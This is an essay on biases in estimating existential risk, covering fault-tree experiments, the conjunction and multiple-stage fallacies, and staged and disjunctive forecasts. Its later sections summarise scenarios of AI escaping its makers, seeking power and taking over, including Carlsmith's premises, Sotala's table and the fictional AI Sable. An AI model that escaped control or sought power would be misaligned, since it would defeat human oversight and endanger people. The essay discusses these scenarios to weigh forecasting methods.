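The same three psychologists describe the experiment in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures were due to each cause on the diagram. The full version had six named causes and a branch for "all other problems". One group saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Based on the answers of students who saw the full diagram, this group's share for "all other problems" should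 have risen from 7.8% to 46.8%. It only doubled, and the students assigned most of the missing failures to the causes still on the page. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did almost as badly.

This result is about how people divide up failures that have already happened, so it cannot show that they underestimate the likelihood of failure. A second study by Slovic and colleagues gave more direct evidence. People who saw a shortened diagram thought a car was less likely to fail to start, for any reason, than people who saw the complete one.

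Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested several explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees* and attributed the underestimation mainly to availability, meaning that people do not think of causes the tree leaves out. The error also arose partly because people were unsure which branch a cause belonged to. According to *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, knowledge of the subject helps, but even people who know more do not fully correct for the missing branches.

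Yudkowsky does not mention fault trees in section 5.5, though they support his argument better than the marbles do. People who judge the danger to humanity from a short list of threats are in much the same position as the students with the shortened diagram, and are likely to underestimate it for the same reason.

The remedy seems to be to lengthen the list, but this causes an error of its own. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people thought a branch more important when they saw it as two separate branches. The car had not acquired a new way to fail. The noise account gives a rule for this. If a person estimates n separate cases, no two of which can happen together, the estimates will on average add up to more than that person's estimate for the whole category, and the excess is

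(n − 1) × d

With five cases and a d of 5%, the estimate rises by 20 percentage points. Someone could raise their own estimate for "a pandemic kills a billion people" by that much just by dividing it into five kinds of pandemic, without learning anything new. Fischhoff mentions another possible cause, which is that people assign a small but excessive probability to anything they consider possible. Someone who won't assign any disaster less than 1%, and who considers ten independent ones, is committed to a chance of almost 10% that at least one will happen, even if the real risk of each is one in a million.

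Scientists experienced this in the 1970s, when leading researchers on recombinant DNA (DNA that combines material from different organisms) drew public attention to the remote danger that new organisms might escape and contaminate the world. Slovic and colleagues write that the researchers soon regretted it, because the more frightening scenarios got the most publicity and people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

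Naming a failure path can therefore correct an estimate or inflate it, and we can't tell which from the higher number alone. Loosemore raised a similar difficulty in objecting to the forecasting experiments. For cars, we could find out from a garage's records. For threats that have never happened, the best available check may be to divide the same list in several ways and see whether the total changes. If the total grows with the number of headings, at least part of it comes from how the list was divided.

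### Five safeguards

These results bear on Yudkowsky's example of a reassurance that rests on A, B, C, D and E. If each of the five has a 95% chance of holding, the chance of a breakdown depends on whether humanity needs all five or only one, and on whether they can fail together.

| Arrangement | Chance of a breakdown if the safeguards are independent | Possible range if they are not |
|---|---|---|
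| All five must hold | 23% | 5% to 25% |
| Any one is enough | About 1 in 3.2 million | 0% to 5% |

When all five must hold, Yudkowsky is right to be alarmed. A listener who anchors on the 95% will feel far safer than they should, although no experiment in the chapter tests how people respond to reassurances like this. The 23% is the chance that the reassurance fails, and the chance of extinction is lower if some failures are survivable. Whether the five are independent hardly matters here, since the worst possible figure is only about two points higher than 23%.

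When any one safeguard is enough, the chance that they all fail depends heavily on whether they are independent. Five backup pumps that each have a 5% chance of failing are little better than one if they all run off the same power line. The chance of losing all five could then be as high as 5%, 160,000 times the figure for independent pumps. Someone who hears a reassurance of this kind should ask what single event could defeat every safeguard on the list, and what the list leaves out. A list of five reasons not to worry is a shortened fault tree, and whoever wrote it may not have thought of F, a sixth possibility.

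### Extinction as a disjunction

Yudkowsky is correct that human extinction in the next century is a disjunction, but this tells us very little about how likely it is. Any disjunction of disasters can be rewritten as the failure of a conjunction of escapes:

P(at least one disaster) = 1 − P(escaping every disaster)

Seven independent disasters with a 10% chance each give a 52% chance of extinction, while seven with a 0.1% chance each give 0.7%. Both are disjunctions of seven events, so the difference comes entirely from the individual probabilities, each of which needs its own argument.

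Rewriting the event this way helps Yudkowsky's argument in one respect, because people who overrate conjunctions should be too confident that humanity will escape every disaster. But each disaster is also a conjunction. For a virus to cause extinction, it has to emerge, evade every attempt to contain it, reach even the most isolated communities, and leave too few survivors to recover. People who overrate conjunctions should find that sequence too believable as well. They would then overrate each disaster but underrate the chance that at least one happens, and no experiment has measured which error is larger for risks of this kind.

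Many things could cause a near-extinction, but extinction also requires every group of people to die out, wherever they live. In a footnote elsewhere in the chapter, Yudkowsky reports Cirkovic's suggestion that the eruption of Toba, about 75,000 years ago, may count as a near-extinction, since genetic evidence suggests that only a few thousand people survived it, or perhaps even fewer. Those survivors were enough for the species to continue.

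People can estimate the probability of some disjunctions without adding up the separate routes. Slovic and colleagues report that about 1 in 300 new dams fails when the reservoir is first filled, and an engineer can get that figure by counting dams, without listing the ways a dam can collapse. There are no past human extinctions to count, so anyone estimating the probability of one in the next century will probably have to start from a list of possible causes. The length of the list and the way they divide it up will affect the estimate.

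## How researchers on existential risk used the argument

Near the end of the chapter, Yudkowsky warns that any true idea that makes people uncomfortable will resemble at least one known psychological error, so a reader who has learned a list of errors can find grounds to reject almost anything. Besides naming the burdensome details and arguing about the facts first, he says, people should watch their own reasoning more closely than anyone else's. In his example, a reviewer says that a novelist whose book has an asteroid destroy civilization cannot cope with a complex technological society. That may be sound literary criticism, but people can learn how often asteroids strike only from astronomy and the historical record. He also thinks that people who apply the research on overconfidence only to their opponents end up worse off than if they had never heard of it.

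Readers could also find the argument without the rules in two blog posts that Yudkowsky published in September 2007, the year before the book came out. He ends *Conjunction Fallacy* by asking readers whether they have a favourite futurist and how many details that futurist attaches to predictions. This invites readers to count details, though Yudkowsky had already admitted in his criticism of Kurzweil that counting them was not enough.

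The other post, *Burdensome Details*, is more practical. Yudkowsky says that the analysts in Istanbul, none of whom saw both statements, should have recoiled from the word "and" and cut their estimate by a factor of at least four. Dividing by four would have brought the 0.47% for an invasion and a diplomatic break down to about 0.12%, just below the other group's 0.14% for the break alone. But he took the factor from this one experiment, and the right cut for a different detail might be much smaller or much larger. He adds that thinking of possible reasons for a break might also have helped the forecasters. This would have raised the estimate for the break alone, so it partly answers Loosemore's objection.

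In another experiment, 68% of participants thought President Reagan more likely to both support unmarried mothers and cut money for local governments than to support unmarried mothers. Yudkowsky suggests scoring such predictions by adding up the "absurdity" of the two claims in bits, where each bit halves the probability. If the cuts are worth one bit and the support four, the total is five bits, or a probability of 1 in 32. The sum is correct only if the second claim is scored assuming the first is true, because a president who had helped unmarried mothers might also be less likely to cut other spending.

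The most useful advice in the post is to take each detail separately and ask how anyone could know it, because good evidence for one part of a story is not evidence for the rest. For example, a futurist who describes China refusing to abide by an agreement on nanotechnology should be able to say why it would be China.

Yudkowsky presented the argument at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, where a reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) called his use of the conjunction fallacy "a ridiculous example". The reporter objected that plausible does not mean probable, and that it is rational to believe more readily that something happened after hearing why it happened. Yudkowsky makes the first point himself, and the analysts in Istanbul had given probabilities. The second point is reasonable for past events with a known cause, but in a forecast the cause is another event that may not happen.

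The reporter had a better objection about money, which the conjunction rule does not help answer. Yudkowsky had asked why the nation spends millions on football and so little on existential threats. The reporter replied that people disagree about which threats are existential, and that the choice involves values that scientists cannot settle for everyone.

### Replacing the single story

In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) complained that the best-known futurists each concentrate on one scenario, and that even experts are too confident in scenarios they can easily picture. They offered a web application, The Uncertain Future, which Yudkowsky's employer, the Singularity Institute, had developed mainly in the summer of 2008.

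The application divides the question of when human-level AI will arrive into four parts. The Uncertain Future's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"* lists them: whether such AI is possible at all, how long it will take if nothing unusual happens, what happens if a nuclear war or another catastrophe interrupts the research, and what happens if methods of boosting human brains speed it up. For each component question, users draw a curve that spreads their probability over a range of answers, such as how much computing power a model of the brain would need, rather than picking the likeliest answer. The program then combines the curves into a distribution of dates.

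Many users found that they had assigned less than half of their total probability to the scenario they had considered the main one. For example, someone who is 70% sure of each of four independent assumptions should give only a 24% chance to a scenario that requires all four.

The program treats a user's uncertainties as independent, though, and The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that they are not. If imitating a brain requires copying every neuron, engineers will need both more computing power and better scanners, so learning that one will be late is a reason to expect the other to be late too. The designers therefore recommend the method as a second opinion. If the program's combined estimate differs wildly from a person's overall impression, at least one of them is wrong, and it may be the program's estimate.

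Rayhawk and colleagues reason much as Yudkowsky does, but they cite Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 paper for the psychology. They also cite Yudkowsky's chapter on AI, but not his chapter on biases in the same book. He may well have influenced colleagues at such a small institute, though no citation shows it.

Yudkowsky's influence is clearer in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018), which borrows the phrase "burdensome details" and links to the 2007 post. In it, Kaj Sotala summarizes his own book chapter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He writes that most discussion had assumed that a research group builds an AGI, which becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. He thinks critics are right to call this scenario very specific, and that anyone who concentrates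 on it is likely to miss other dangers.

His first remedy is to drop the condition that an AGI must surpass people at everything to be dangerous, because great skill at cyberwarfare, biological warfare or manipulating people might be enough. This applies the conjunction rule correctly, since an AI with the abilities needed to take over the world is at least as probable as a superintelligence with those abilities.

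Sotala then breaks the story into parts, each of which could go more than one way. An AI might gain a decisive advantage over humanity or only enough power to cause a catastrophe. It might escape, its owners might release it for profit, or it might officially be just an adviser to a company whose managers no longer dare to ignore its advice. There might be one AI or many. One combination gives the familiar takeover, and another gives a world in which companies and governments hand over one function after another until they depend on AI completely.

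Taking one entry from each of four headings in Sotala's table gives 324 combinations, and a fifth heading covers how capable an AI must be before it turns on people. The number of combinations does not measure the probability of a disaster. Some combinations make little sense, and all of them require somebody to build a dangerous AGI, so their combined probability cannot exceed the probability of that happening. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia, describes the general form, in which a disaster might happen if two conditions both hold or if a third holds by itself. Most real risks probably combine "and" and "or" in this way, so an analyst who uses only one of them has simplified the risk.

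### The multiple-stage fallacy

By 2016 Yudkowsky was worried that some people were taking the lesson of the conjunction fallacy too far. He described them as dividing an event into stages, giving each a probability and multiplying these to get a tiny answer, while warning everyone else about the fallacy. He had called this the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", also the title of Loosemore's message ten years earlier, and renamed it the multiple-stage fallacy.

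His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at about 75%.

Yudkowsky accepts that a low estimate in 2015 might not have been crazy. The gap between Silver's estimate and the traders' in March is stronger evidence of a mistake, though the traders had also seen how Trump won the earlier stages, which Silver's list could not include. Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes that can make the result too small when someone multiplies the probabilities of a series of stages.

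The first is to forget that each probability must assume success at every earlier stage. For three stages, the formula for a conjunction becomes

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose Trump had a 50% chance of passing each of Silver's six stages, considered separately. If the stages were independent, his chance of passing all six would be 1.6%. If a single hidden fact decided all of them, such as Trump being far more popular than commentators thought, it would be 50%. Yudkowsky argues that people who know the formula can still get the answer wrong, because they change their minds much less when they imagine four surprising victories than when they see them.

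People also avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%. If ten stages each have a 95% chance of being passed, the chance of passing all ten is 60%, but a cautious forecaster who puts each at 80% gets 11%. Costello and Watts's account of noisy memory predicts a similar error, with people estimating the chance of a 98% event at about 88%. Someone who multiplied ten such estimates for independent events would get 28%, when the true chance of all ten happening is 82%.

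Finally, forecasters may treat a stage as necessary when the outcome can happen without it. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives Silver's sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, as an example. Trump won enough delegates beforehand, so the fight never took place. In his original post, Yudkowsky had not considered this mistake important in Silver's case.

Yudkowsky also called a blog post by Jeff Kaufman an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example". Kaufman had broken down the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work into a long list of things that could go wrong. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities did assume that nothing earlier had gone wrong, and that he had considered only one route to success because he thought it far likelier than the others. He also resented the suggestion that he wanted cryonics to fail, since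 he would love it to work.

By the chapter's own rules, Kaufman had the stronger argument in this exchange. Yudkowsky had not named any probability that was too pessimistic. A commenter did, pointing out that Kaufman's figures gave about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen and stay frozen without mishap. If that did happen, it would probably be because cryonics had become large and successful, which would also improve the prospects for research on revival. Another commenter remembered top forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, using staged estimates all the time with no reputation for inaccuracy. That is only a recollection, but Yudkowsky offered no record of results against the method.

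### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known staged estimate of existential risk is by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy. He estimated how likely it was that AI systems seeking power against their makers' wishes would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He posted a draft on 28 April 2021, and within two days a commenter had replied with a link to *Burdensome Details*.

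| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands power and outdoes people at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong reasons to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| A safe version is much harder to make than an unsafe one that still looks attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
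| Humanity loses power to them for good | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He said he hoped to help people argue productively more than to defend the 5%. The Uncertain Future's designers gave a similar reason for separating the parts: two people who only repeat different totals learn nothing from each other. With six premises, they can find out which one they disagree about.

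Carlsmith made each probability conditional on the earlier premises, so he did not make the first mistake in its crude form. Cautious estimates can still make the product much lower, though. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises raises the total from 5% to 12%. By 2022, Carlsmith had raised his own estimate to above 10%. The premises also leave out some routes to catastrophe. For example, a careless company could release a dangerous system even if a safe one were just as easy to build, which would not satisfy the third premise. So if the six figures are right, their product is a minimum for the probability of this kind of catastrophe.

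Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed the draft in 2021 and put the risk above 77%. In a post the following year, *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, he also rejected the draft's conjunctive structure. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* cites the post as a model in which any one of several conditions can cause the catastrophe. Soares argues that survival requires many things to go right. Researchers must work out how to make AI safe, the organizations that have the AI must be run well enough to use the solution, and conditions in the rest of the world must allow them to use it.

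This argument also has stages, but they lead to survival. The three requirements may not be independent, since all of them could depend on whether people take the danger seriously. A critic could accuse Soares of underestimating the chance of meeting each requirement and ignoring other ways to survive, just as a critic could accuse Carlsmith of underestimating the chance of each stage and ignoring other routes to catastrophe.

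Yudkowsky's 2016 warning mostly completes his chapter. People are likely to rate a vivid story too highly when they judge it as a whole, and too low when they multiply a long list of timid estimates. The chapter already covers the mistake of leaving out other routes in its discussion of disjunctions. But Yudkowsky also wrote in 2016 that he had never used this style of reasoning "from beginning to end". That is hard to reconcile with *Burdensome Details*, which adds one bit to four bits and so multiplies two probabilities without conditioning the second on the first. The chapter's complaint about reassurances that depend on A, B, C, D and E is open to the same criticism, because anyone who lists enough things that must go right can make any safety plan look hopeless.

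### Detailed stories in 2025

In April 2025 a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story told in instalments that each cover a few months. In the story, an American company uses AI to automate its own research, and the reader can choose between two endings, each a conjunction of dozens of events. AI kills nearly everyone in one ending, and the company slows down in time in the other.

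The writers, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, compared their work to the American military's war games about a conflict over Taiwan. They said that filling in the whole picture had made them notice questions they would otherwise have missed, and that concrete predictions would let people check later who had been right. They later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. A title that names one year does not convey that even the most likely year can have less than an even chance of being right.

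A reader of *Burdensome Details* had defended such stories years before, commenting that most futurists mean that something like this will happen, and that many people grasp an abstract danger only through an example. *Frankenstein* conveys the danger of reckless experiments, though nobody expects its plot to come true. The reader also saw a risk that people would mistake the invented details for the claim itself. Loosemore had likewise suggested in 2006 that futurists often offer details as a cluster of likely influences, without claiming that all of them will occur. Two days after *AI 2027* came out, someone replied to it with a link to *Burdensome Details*, and other readers voted the comment down to minus five points.

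Yudkowsky himself, with Soares, told a detailed story that September in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The middle of the book follows an invented AI called Sable, which escapes from the company that made it and eventually causes human extinction. They argue that the ending is much easier to predict than the route, and they do not present the story as a forecast of how events will go. They compare this to a beginner playing a champion chess program, who can foresee losing without being able to foresee the program's moves.

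This is consistent with the conjunction rule, under which extinction by any route is at least as likely as extinction by Sable's. The chess comparison, however, assumes a much stronger opponent that is playing to win. The book's other chapters have to show that AI will be like that, and the Sable story should not persuade a reader who found them unconvincing. The story can properly persuade someone who believed that a computer program had no way to kill people, because a single workable route refutes that belief. A critic of the story should then say which step would not work, as the chapter recommends.

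Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made a similar argument in his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thought the book's story was needlessly dramatic and objected that it relied on a sudden technical advance that made Sable, the story's AI, far more capable almost at once. This leap is a burdensome detail if AI can become dangerous without it; otherwise, Yudkowsky and Soares have to argue for it.

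Other critics object to the attention these stories attract. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that tales of superintelligence distract people from the AI systems that already control parts of their lives. Yudkowsky's chapter made a related complaint that vivid threats draw money away from broader defences. Neither complaint shows that the threat is improbable, and a government that accepted both would still need to estimate the danger before deciding how much attention to give it.
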